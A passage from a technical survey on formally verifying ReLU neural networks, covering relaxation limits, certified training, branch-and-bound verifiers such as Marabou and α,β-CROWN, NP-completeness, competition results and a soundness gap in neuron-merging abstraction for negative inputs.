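which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function is precise under the triangle. The proof has three steps:

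1. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces. Some point on the diagonal x = y therefore has a neighbourhood in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal.
2. In that neighbourhood, the triangle's bounds on the network are no tighter than its bounds on a network whose only ReLU is ReLU(x − y).
3. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), and its upper bound is too high.

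The maximum is both convex and monotone, so the result rules out precision even for functions with both properties. This is odd, since finding the exact upper bound of an increasing function on a box takes only one evaluation, at the top corner.

The theorem concerns bounds with zero error on every box, and the conclusion changes if a small error is allowed. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every ε > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are correct to within ε. That result doesn't show that the network is small or that training would find it.

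### Limits of bounding neurons jointly

Bounding y and ReLU(x − y) together gives the exact upper bound on max(x, y) over the unit square. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that bounding them together adds the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding y to both sides gives max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1.

But joint bounds can still be too loose for some networks. Mao and colleagues study the tightest convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which uses the smallest convex region containing every input-output pair the layer can produce. They prove that, for every convex polytope of inputs and every number T, this relaxation gives some ReLU network a lower bound that is too low by at least T, and another an upper bound that is too high by at least T.

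Their example starts with two inputs between −1 and 1. Two neurons with outputs u₁ and u₂ can produce the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The rest of the network computes

|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The true minimum is 1. But (1, 1) is the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex region that contains those two pairs also contains (1, 1), where the expression is 0. The lower bound is therefore at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by a large enough number makes the error as large as desired.

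Handling several layers together doesn't remove the problem either. The error can still be arbitrarily large when a relaxation treats any fixed fraction of a network's layers jointly, say 99%. Mao and colleagues show this by inserting layers that only copy their inputs, until no block of layers can connect the two parts of the example directly. Only a relaxation of the entire network at once is always exact, and computing that is no easier than the original query. The theorem also extends to common smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, and the proofs are computer-checked.

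Mao and colleagues also prove that for every network and every fixed input polytope, there is a network that computes the same function on that polytope and for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. They construct it by clipping the original output to its true minimum and maximum. They acknowledge that this is not a practical method, since it requires already knowing the bounds that the verifier is supposed to find.

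They contrast this with what single-neuron relaxations can do, but the two theorems have different conditions. The impossibility theorem for the triangle requires exact bounds on every box, while the clipping theorem fixes one region. On one fixed region, clipping gives exact bounds even with intervals, as in Network B, which is ReLU(x) clipped at 0.5. Clipping the maximum of x and y at 1 also gives the exact upper bound on the unit square. But if both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the clipping has no effect, and the triangle gives an upper bound of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The unclipped maximum is better evidence for multi-neuron relaxations, because their joint bound on it is exact on every box.

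### Networks trained to be easy to certify

In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, the gap almost disappeared for the network trained on relaxation bounds. This approach, called certified training, uses an incomplete verifier to compute a lower bound on every margin, and the training loss uses these bounds in place of the actual margins. The loss falls when the verifier can prove more, so training favours weights for which the relaxation is tight.

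De Palma compares two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 2/255. The first network, trained only on attacked images, classifies 88.23% of the test images correctly, and 73.26% under a strong attack. A complete verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. De Palma then trained the second network with the first as its teacher and added interval bounds to the training. This network classifies 81.55% of the test images correctly, and 70.71% under the attack, but the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images.

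Averages over six training runs of the second method show how results change with the dataset and the radius:

| Dataset | Classes | ε | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2/255 | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 1/255 | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1,000 | 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% |

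De Palma tuned the settings on the evaluation images, as is common in this field, so the figures may be slightly optimistic. The figures also rely on a complete verifier for images that interval bounds and CROWN fail to certify. For a different architecture, which that verifier doesn't support, De Palma used CROWN alone. It certified 53.63% of the CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, for a network with 74.01% accuracy. An incomplete verifier can therefore be quite useful on its own if the network suits it.

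The loosest relaxation usually works best for training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier research that attributes this to tighter relaxations making the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. In De Palma's collection of published results, training with intervals beats a method that adds CROWN bounds on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 (56.18% versus 53.97% certified), but the method with CROWN bounds leads on TinyImageNet (22.14% versus 19.82%). Baader and colleagues suggest that tighter relaxations could produce better networks if researchers solved the optimisation problems.

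The best recent methods combine interval bounds with training on attacked images. The combined loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it guarantees nothing by itself. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier produces them after training.

Progress in certified training may also be slower than individual papers suggest. Most papers compare methods at a single setting, although each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several methods across the whole trade-off with similar effort, and no method was best at every point. They found that many earlier results came from poorly tuned settings and that recent advances are much smaller than reported, especially at larger perturbation radii.

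Certified training can also make verification faster. De Palma estimates that verifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 30 hours for the network trained for ε = 2/255 and about 3 hours for the one trained for ε = 8/255, whose loss gives far more weight to interval bounds. Part of the difference may come from images that an attack quickly shows not to be robust.

Complete verifiers benefit from cheap bounds too, because they split a difficult query into cases and run an incomplete verifier on each one.

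## How splitting into cases makes a verifier complete

The triangle relaxation is inexact only at unstable neurons. A complete verifier can remove this error by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. In the simplest version, it does this for every unstable neuron:

1. Compute sound bounds for every neuron. Suppose that k neurons are unstable. Each of the others is always on or always off.
2. Choose "on" or "off" for each of the k neurons, which gives 2ᵏ cases. "On" adds the constraint z ≥ 0 and replaces the neuron's output h with z. "Off" adds z ≤ 0 and replaces h with 0.
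3. No ReLU is left in any of these cases, so every sum and the output are linear functions of the input x. The added constraints are then linear inequalities in x. Together with the input box, they describe a region with flat sides.
4. For each case, solve a linear program. It either finds the largest output in the region or shows that the region is empty.
5. If no case has an output above c, the property holds, because every permitted input belongs to at least one case. If some case does, the linear program also gives an input that reaches this output. The linear function agrees with the network there, so the input is a real counterexample.

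The method solves finitely many linear programs, each in finite time, so it always stops with the right answer. It is complete even in the strictest sense defined earlier, at least in exact arithmetic.

Solving every case takes too long when k is large. There are about a million cases when k = 20 and about 10¹⁵ when k = 50. At a million linear programs per second, the latter would take 36 years. Practical verifiers therefore split one neuron at a time, compute a quick bound on each half, and split further only the halves that are still undecided. No branch can be longer than k splits, so the guarantee is the same, but the search can end much earlier.

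### Splitting network A once

Network A computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1. It has two unstable neurons, so there are up to four cases. The triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 0.75, which is too high to prove A(x) ≤ 0.6. Splitting the first neuron divides the inputs at x = 0.

- In the "off" half, x is between −1 and 0, so h₁ = 0. The second neuron's sum is between −1.5 and −0.5, so this neuron is off too. The output is 0 throughout.
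- In the "on" half, x is between 0 and 1, so h₁ = x. The second neuron is still unstable, with a sum between −0.5 and 0.5. The triangle requires h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, which gives A(x) ≤ x − max(0, x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5.

The two upper bounds are 0 and 0.5. Both are below 0.6, so the property holds, and the verifier never has to split the second neuron.

Looser bounds require more splits. Interval arithmetic still gives an upper bound of 1 in the "on" half, because it combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0.

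### The bound has to use the split constraints

Step 2 of the argument replaces the ReLU with a linear function and restricts the inputs. A program that skips the restriction is still sound, but it can lose completeness. The table shows all four cases of network A. The last column is the largest output when the program omits the split constraints and maximises over the whole interval from −1 to 1.

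| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs in this case | Output formula | Maximum in this case | Maximum over −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | x | 0.5 | 1 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| off | on | none | 0.5 − x | no inputs | 1.5 |

Without the constraints, the bounds for two of the four cases stay above 0.6. One of these bounds covers inputs that belong to other cases, and the other is for a case that contains no inputs. No neurons are left to split, so the program can only return "unknown", although the property is true and the network is linear in every case.

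This is easy to miss because a program can record a split by changing a neuron's bounds, for example by setting the upper bound of the second neuron's sum to 0. That fixes h₂ = 0, but bound propagation still ends with a maximum over the original input box. A linear program that includes x ≤ 0.5 as a constraint avoids this.

### Reluplex and Marabou

One family of complete verifiers comes from SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving, which combines a search over true-or-false choices with a solver for a particular kind of arithmetic. In a direct encoding, the solver chooses whether each ReLU is on or off. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that n ReLUs can lead to 2ⁿ subproblems, in practice as well as in theory. They report that earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

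Their algorithm, Reluplex, delays the choice for as long as possible. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs that keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs out-of-bounds values one after another. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, z for its input and h for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate h = ReLU(z). It repairs these violations in the same way as out-of-bounds values.

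On network A, the solver might search for values with h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.6, starting from x = 0, h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0. These values satisfy all the linear constraints, but h₁ should be ReLU(0) = 0. Raising x to 0.6 repairs the first neuron. The second neuron's sum is now 0.1, so h₂ has to rise to 0.1. That lowers the output to 0.5, so h₁ has to rise to 0.7. The same repairs then repeat, with every value 0.1 higher each round. If x had no upper limit, they could go on forever.

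Splitting the second neuron into its two cases proves that the output cannot reach 0.6. If the neuron is on, then x ≥ 0.5, so the first neuron is also on and the output is exactly 0.5. If it is off, then x ≤ 0.5, so h₁ and the output are both at most 0.5. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies Reluplex to convolutional networks, explains that the solver may have to split some ReLUs to guarantee termination, but that in many cases it doesn't need to. In the experiments of Katz and colleagues, being able to ignore many of the ReLUs was enough for the solver to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

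Katz and colleagues use "complete" in another sense when they describe simplex as a set of rules. The rules are complete because, for any input, some sequence of steps leads to SAT or UNSAT. A program that applies the rules in a bad order may never reach either result, so termination depends on how it picks the next variable.

Marabou is a later solver from some of the same researchers. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe it as combining a specialised convex optimisation procedure with bounds that are quick to compute, and as dividing queries into parts that run in parallel. When recent versions prove a case UNSAT, they also identify which of the on/off choices caused the contradiction and store that combination, so they can discard every later case that contains it. In network A, one such combination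 is "first neuron off, second neuron on".

### An integer program with on/off variables

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, explain that verifiers of this type use a binary variable to indicate whether a neuron is on or off. For an unstable neuron with l ≤ z ≤ u, the standard constraints are

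h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a is 0 or 1

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z this gives h = z, and since h ≥ 0, z ≥ 0 too. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and z ≤ 0. The encoding is therefore exact, and it includes the split constraints automatically.

This is called a "big-M" encoding, after the large constant M that switches a constraint off when it shouldn't apply. Here the constants are u and −l. They must be large enough, because if the true sum can exceed u, the program excludes real behaviour of the network and the verifier becomes unsound. But constants that are larger than necessary slow the search. The solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, and eliminating a from the constraints then gives the triangle relaxation. For network A, the first bound is therefore 0.75 again. Setting l = −100 and u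 = 100 for both neurons would also be correct, but the first bound would be 50.25.

The solver then does its own case splitting. Setting a₁ to 0 and then to 1 in network A gives maxima of 0 and 0.5, the same as the split at x = 0. This approach lets verification use decades of work on general-purpose optimisation software. König and colleagues point out that the resulting programs can still take a lot of time and memory to solve.

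### Branch and bound on a GPU

Both approaches above fit the general scheme of bounding each case cheaply and splitting only the undecided ones, which is called branch and bound. The leading tools now compute these bounds on graphics processors (GPUs), which can handle many cases at once. α,β-CROWN works in roughly this order:

1. Run an attack search. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Try to prove the property with linear bounds of the CROWN type, improving the slopes by gradient steps.
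3. If that fails, split an unstable neuron and compute bounds for the new cases in parallel. Repeat until no case is left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Ordinary CROWN bounds have exactly the weakness described above. Kaulen and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN brings the split constraints into bound propagation through an algorithm called β-CROWN. The idea is to add each constraint to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the case where network A's first neuron is on and its second is off, the output is x and one of the constraints is x ≤ 0.5. For every input in this case, β(0.5 − x) is at least 0, so

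A(x) ≤ x + β(0.5 − x) = (1 − β)x + 0.5β

Over the whole interval from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is at most |1 − β| + 0.5β. This bound is 1 when β = 0, which leaves the case undecided, and falls to the true maximum of 0.5 when β = 1. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for a good value with gradient steps instead of a linear programming solver.

The method also works for the case that contains no inputs. There the output formula is 0.5 − x, and the constraints are x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. A multiplier of 1 on the second constraint gives the bound 0.5 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0, which is below 0.6. Larger multipliers on both constraints can push the bound as low as desired.

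The best multipliers give a fully split case the same bound as the linear program, by linear programming duality. But gradient steps might not reach the best multipliers. A verifier that uses gradient steps can restore completeness by solving the linear program exactly for any fully split case that remains undecided.

α,β-CROWN can also split the input region instead of the neurons, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes, but then there is no fixed number of cases after which the search must end.

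### NP-completeness

A cleverer algorithm probably cannot avoid an exponential number of cases in the worst case, because verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues stated this result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

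The first of the two claims in NP-completeness is that the problem is in NP, which means that every SAT answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check quickly. Here the certificate can be a list of which neurons are on and which are off. Given that list, solving a single linear program confirms that a counterexample exists.

The second claim is that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The proof translates logical formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron

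ReLU(b − a − c)

then outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. One such neuron for each clause, added up, gives 0 exactly when all the clauses are true. The inputs could also be fractions, so the network needs a second output to rule these out. For each input x it adds up

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

which equals the smaller of x and 1 − x when x lies between 0 and 1, and so is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes both sums 0. A fast complete verifier would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and so for every problem in NP.

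The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark consists of networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 queries. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 9 of the 50 true properties. This fits the theory, since a single input is enough to disprove a property, while a proof has to cover every case.

So unless P = NP, no complete verifier can run in time polynomial in the size of the network on every query. The result doesn't establish how common the slow queries are, and many large networks are much easier to verify than the worst case.

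### How far complete verifiers reach

The regular track of the 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks, with 2,699 queries in total. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of them, or 95%. All 124 unsolved queries came from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Networks | Queries | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100 | image classifiers, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 200 | 129 | 71 |
| cora | image classifiers, 7 layers of 250 neurons | 180 | 153 | 27 |
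| tinyimagenet | image classifier, 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 175 | 25 |
| metaroom | image classifiers for indoor scenes | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| the other 12 | mostly small networks or few inputs | 2,019 | 2,019 | 0 |

"Unsolved" covers timeouts, crashes and "unknown" answers. Timeouts are probably the main reason for a complete verifier, since most limits were short.

The other tools settled fewer queries. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 and PyRAT third with 2,092.

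The overall rate of 95% depends on the mix of benchmarks. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplies 1,080 of the queries, all on networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without it, the rate is 92%. Some image benchmarks exclude queries that plain CROWN could already prove, which lowers the rate because the remaining queries are harder than a random sample of images.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how difficult it is to verify. In the competition's extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those queries change only a single pixel. It settled only 125 of 200 queries about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers contain nonlinear operations other than ReLUs, so the 2ᵏ argument doesn't apply to them directly. The transformer queries were also deliberately chosen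 to be difficult.

The Relusplitter benchmark tests the effect of unstable neurons more directly. It rewrites the network in an existing query to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the benchmark's 220 queries, and PyRAT settled 77. These totals include some of the original queries, so they don't isolate the effect of the rewriting.

Competition results also depend on how well developers have tuned their tools to the benchmarks. König and colleagues instead tested complete verifiers from the position of an ordinary user, on 79 networks, using about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. They found that no verifier was best on all queries, and that the best ones often solved different queries. A user with enough computing power can therefore benefit from running several verifiers in parallel and taking the first answer.

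The 2025 results may no longer reflect the best tools, as VNN-COMP scheduled its next edition for July 2026.

### Choosing which neuron to split

The order of the splits doesn't affect completeness, but it can change the running time enormously. After a bad early split, the verifier has to do much of the same work in both halves. Most verifiers choose which neuron to split using a quick formula based on the neuron's current bounds. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether spending more time on the first few choices is worthwhile.

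In their method, the verifier tries out several splits before it commits to one. In Marabou, this works as follows:

1. Shortlist the 10 unstable neurons whose on/off state looks least certain.
2. For each of them, simulate both halves of the split. In each half, split a second neuron chosen by the usual formula, and recompute the bounds.
3. Count how many other neurons the new bounds have fixed as on or off. If a split fixes a neurons in one half and b in the other, its score is ab/(a + b + 1). The same formula combines the scores when the simulation goes two levels deep.
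4. Split the neuron with the highest score.

The formula gives balanced splits a higher score. Fixing 5 neurons in each half scores 25/11, or about 2.3, while fixing 9 in one half and 1 in the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8. The verifier uses this formula only for the first five levels of the search and then returns to its usual one.

Davis and colleagues added lookahead to two existing formulas in Marabou, BaBSR and pseudo-impact. With a limit of 30 minutes for each query, the numbers of solved queries were:

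| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP (regions defined by activation patterns) | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys (networks in computer systems) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, four networks | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |
| Total | 2,355 | 1,192 | 1,228 | 1,174 | 1,201 |

The abstract's "up to 57% more solved instances" refers to the increase from 30 to 47 on NAP. Across all the benchmarks, the gain is 3% for BaBSR and 2% for pseudo-impact. The NAP result is also sensitive to the lookahead depth. Davis and colleagues tried five other depths, and at four of them the verifier solved only 36 queries.

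α,β-CROWN already simulates one level of splitting for each choice, so lookahead had less to add. It raised the number of solved queries from 617 to 619 out of 1,072. On the true properties that needed splitting, it did reduce the average time, by 15% to 24% depending on the network.

Lookahead takes extra time up front, so it suits hard queries better than easy ones. It cut one NN4Sys query from 538 seconds to 66, but lengthened an easy NAP query from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

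The simulations can also prove facts that hold in the whole region. Suppose a neuron's sum is at least 0.1 in one half of a simulated split and at least 0.3 in the other. Every input is in one of the halves, so the sum is at least 0.1 everywhere and the neuron is always on. Davis and colleagues used this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they considered it unsound because tighter bounds on one neuron can lead to looser bounds on another. That reason doesn't seem right, because a looser bound is still valid in its half. The smaller of the two lower bounds is therefore valid everywhere, though it sometimes doesn't improve on the existing bound.

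*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) proves this and uses such facts in both verifiers. Before the search starts, the method assumes that each unstable neuron is on, then that it is off, and computes quick bounds each time. It records which assumptions are impossible and which force another neuron on or off. In network A, for example, the second neuron can only be on if the first one is. A fast solver for logical formulas then combines these facts to rule out cases before the verifier computes any bounds for them.

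| Verifier | Benchmark | Queries | Timeouts before | Timeouts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | ACAS Xu | 163 | 40 | 15 |
| Marabou | MNIST | 251 | 122 | 85 |
| Marabou | safeNLP | 1,076 | 238 | 235 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10, three networks | 600 | 62 | 57 |
| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 200 | 26 | 22 |

Almost all the gain came from true properties. On safeNLP, Marabou proved 24 more of them but found 21 fewer counterexamples, which Davis and Wu attribute to chance changes in the search order.

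The choice of verifier can matter more than any of these improvements. Marabou had 20 minutes and four processor cores for each safeNLP query and still timed out on 235. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 safeNLP queries with a GPU and a limit of 20 seconds per query.

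## Merging neurons without losing soundness

CEGAR is meant to reduce a complete verifier's work by giving it a smaller network whose output is never below the original's. Deleting the second neuron of network A produced such a network because that neuron only subtracts from the output. In a larger network, most hidden neurons raise the output through some connections and lower it through others. Elboher and colleagues therefore first rewrite the network so that every hidden neuron affects the output in only one direction.

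### Classifying the neurons

The rewriting copies neurons in two steps. All copies of a neuron have the same incoming weights and bias, so they always have the same value. They differ only in which outgoing connections they keep.

1. Copy each hidden neuron once. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and is "pos", and the other keeps the negative ones and is "neg".
2. Call the output neuron "inc", because raising it raises the output. Then go backwards through the hidden layers and copy each neuron again. One copy keeps the connections to inc neurons in the next layer, and the other keeps the connections to "dec" neurons, which raise the output when their own value falls.

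Each copy from the second step is now either inc or dec. A pos neuron that feeds only inc neurons is inc, and one that feeds only dec neurons is dec. The reverse holds for neg neurons. Every original connection is kept on exactly one copy, so the next layer receives the same sums and the network computes the same function. Each neuron becomes at most four copies, so the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network become at most 1,200.

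Network A requires no copying. The first neuron has an outgoing weight of 1 and is pos and inc, while the second has an outgoing weight of −1 and is neg and dec.

Elboher and colleagues define a neuron as inc if increasing its value strictly increases the output. This definition is too strong, because a later ReLU that is off can cancel the effect. The method only requires that the output never decrease when the neuron's value rises.

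The pos/neg distinction is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues classify neurons only as inc or dec, which at most doubles the network. In their example, a neuron has outgoing weights of 2 and −1 to two inc neurons and 4 to a dec neuron. The weight 2 goes to an inc copy, while −1 and 4 go to a single dec copy. With the pos/neg distinction, −1 and 4 would need separate copies.

### The merge rule

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same hidden layer and have the same type. The merged neuron gets these weights:

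| | Two inc neurons | Two dec neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight from each neuron in the layer before | the larger of the two | the smaller of the two |
| Bias | the larger of the two | the smaller of the two |
| Outgoing weight to each neuron in the next layer | the sum | the sum |

Elboher and colleagues assume that all biases are 0. This loses no generality, since a bias is equivalent to a weight from an extra neuron whose value is always 1. Liu and colleagues state the rule for biases explicitly.

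From here on, network B is a new example with three hidden neurons, not the rewritten version of network A:

B(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(3x) + ReLU(2x), for x from 0 to 1

Its maximum is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, at x = 1. All three outgoing weights are 1, so all three neurons are pos and inc, and any of them can merge. Merging all three gives one neuron with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 3. The merged network is 3·ReLU(3x), and its maximum is 9. It can prove that B(x) ≤ 9 but not that B(x) ≤ 8. Merging only two neurons loses less:

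| Incoming weights of the merged neurons | Resulting network | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| none merged | ReLU(x) + ReLU(3x) + ReLU(2x) | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 2·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(3x) | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(3x) | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 2·ReLU(3x) + ReLU(2x) | 8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3·ReLU(3x) | 9 |

Merging two neurons introduces more error when their incoming weights are further apart. One strategy that Elboher and colleagues propose therefore finds the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights for each possible pair, and merges the pair with the smallest such difference. The choice of pair affects only how tight the result is, so a poor strategy cannot make the method unsound.

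Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer, one for each type. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, so at most 24 hidden neurons would remain, or 12 if neurons were classified only as inc or dec.

### Why the output can only rise

Elboher and colleagues explain the idea behind the rule but omit the proof for lack of space. The proof for two inc neurons goes as follows. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the values they receive from the previous layer, and suppose none is negative. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the incoming weights of one neuron and b₁, …, bₙ those of the other.

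1. Since uₚ ≥ 0, the product max(aₚ, bₚ)·uₚ is at least as large as both aₚuₚ and bₚuₚ. Adding these products and the larger bias gives a sum that is at least as large as either neuron's own sum.
2. The ReLU never decreases, so the merged neuron's value v is at least as large as both original values.
3. In the original network, raise both neurons to v, one after the other. Both are inc, so the output doesn't fall.
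4. The two neurons now have the same value. A neuron in the next layer that gives them weights w₁ and w₂ receives w₁v + w₂v = (w₁ + w₂)v. A single neuron with the summed weight has exactly the same effect.

For dec neurons, the minimum makes v no larger than either original value, and lowering a dec neuron doesn't lower the output.

The only loss is in steps 1 to 3, where the neurons' values rise to v. With several inputs, this loss can be larger than the individual weights suggest. Elboher and colleagues give an example with two inputs in which one neuron has weights 1 and −2 and another has weights 2 and −3. The merged neuron has weights 2 and −2, a pair that neither original has. When the inputs are 1 and 0.9, the original sums are −0.8 and −0.7, so both neurons are off, but the merged neuron's sum is 0.2, so it is on.

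The argument also covers repeated merging. An inc neuron has no negative weights to inc neurons and no positive weights to dec neurons. Merging combines weights by taking their sum, maximum or minimum, which preserves these signs, so every neuron keeps its type. Further merges therefore cannot lower the output.

### What the partition determines

The partition records which original neurons are currently merged together. Within one layer, it determines the result regardless of the order of the merges, because the merged neuron's incoming weights are the maxima (or minima) over its whole group and its outgoing weights are the sums. In network B, merging the neurons with weights 1 and 2 first and adding the third later also gives 3·ReLU(3x).

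Elboher and colleagues conclude that the grouping of neurons alone determines the merged network. Liu and colleagues found that this needs a qualification when neighbouring layers both contain merged neurons. A connection between two merged neurons involves both a sum and a maximum, and the result can depend on which is taken first.

Suppose g₁ and g₂ are in one layer, h₁ and h₂ are in the next, and all four are inc. The weights from g₁ to h₁ and from g₂ to h₂ are 1, and the other two weights are 0.

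- Merging g₁ and g₂ first gives the merged neuron a weight of 1 to h₁ and 1 to h₂. Merging h₁ and h₂ then gives max(1, 1) = 1.
- Merging h₁ and h₂ first gives a weight of 1 from g₁ and 1 from g₂. Merging g₁ and g₂ then gives 1 + 1 = 2.

Both results are sound, because the proof applies to each merge separately. But the partition determines the network only if the order in which layers are merged is also fixed. Merging from the first hidden layer to the last is better, because a maximum of sums is never larger than the corresponding sum of maxima. Liu and colleagues allow any order and record which merges depend on which, so that merges can be undone safely.

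### Inputs below zero

The proof assumes that no incoming value is negative. If uₚ is negative, the larger weight gives the smaller product, and step 1 fails. Values from a hidden layer are outputs of ReLUs, so they are never negative. But the first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, which can be negative.

Take the network

C(x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−2x), for x from −1 to 1

Both neurons are inc. At x = −1, the original network outputs 1 + 2 = 3. The merged neuron has an incoming weight of max(−1, −2) = −1 and an outgoing weight of 2, so the merged network is 2·ReLU(−x). Its maximum output is 2, at x = −1.

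The property C(x) ≤ 2.5 is false for the original network but holds for the merged one, so a sound and complete back-end verifier would return UNSAT. The CEGAR loop would then report a proof in its first round. The check against the original network would not catch the error, because the loop runs that check only on counterexamples.

One repair is to shift the inputs so that they start at 0. If an input x has a lower bound l, replace it with x′ = x − l, and add w·l to the bias of each neuron that receives x with weight w. This doesn't change the function. For network C, l is −1 and the network becomes

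ReLU(1 − x′) + ReLU(2 − 2x′), for x′ from 0 to 2

The merge rule now takes the larger weight, −1, and the larger bias, 2, which gives 2·ReLU(2 − x′). At x′ = 0, which is the old x = −1, the output is 4, above the true value of 3, so soundness is restored. Taking the larger bias is essential here, because a bias of 1 would give 2·ReLU(1 − x′), which is the unsound network 2·ReLU(−x) again.

Shifting can make the result looser elsewhere. At x = 0, network C outputs 0 but the shifted merged network outputs 2. An alternative is to add a layer that splits each input into ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which are never negative. The merged version of C is then 2·ReLU(2·ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)), which outputs 4 at x = −1 and the correct 0 at x = 0. This adds up to two neurons per input, and both are unstable if the input can have either sign. A third option is to leave the first hidden layer unmerged.

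The papers on this method treat the premise inconsistently. Elboher and colleagues allow merging in any hidden layer and state the result for every input. They mention non-negative values only in a figure caption, where the incoming values are ReLU outputs. Liu and colleagues also state their version for every input, without a condition on signs. Network C is a counterexample to both statements as written.

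In *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022) explicitly use the premise in a proof about merged neurons. They write that the incoming values are non-negative because they are outputs of ReLUs, but this reason doesn't cover the first hidden layer. The main example in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) does merge a first hidden layer. The layer's two neurons have incoming weights of 10 and 1 and outgoing weights of 3 and 4, so the merged neuron has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 7. The premise holds in this example because the input lies between 20 and 21. The example would also be safe for negative inputs, because all its neurons would be off. The same is true of network B, so neither example reveals the problem.

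The gap puts a tool at risk only if the tool merges the first hidden layer by this rule, without a repair, on inputs that can be negative. It doesn't show that any published result is wrong. Pixel values between 0 and 1 satisfy the premise. ACAS Xu inputs are normalised and can be negative, so soundness there depends on how the program handles the first hidden layer.

### Freezing a neuron at its bound

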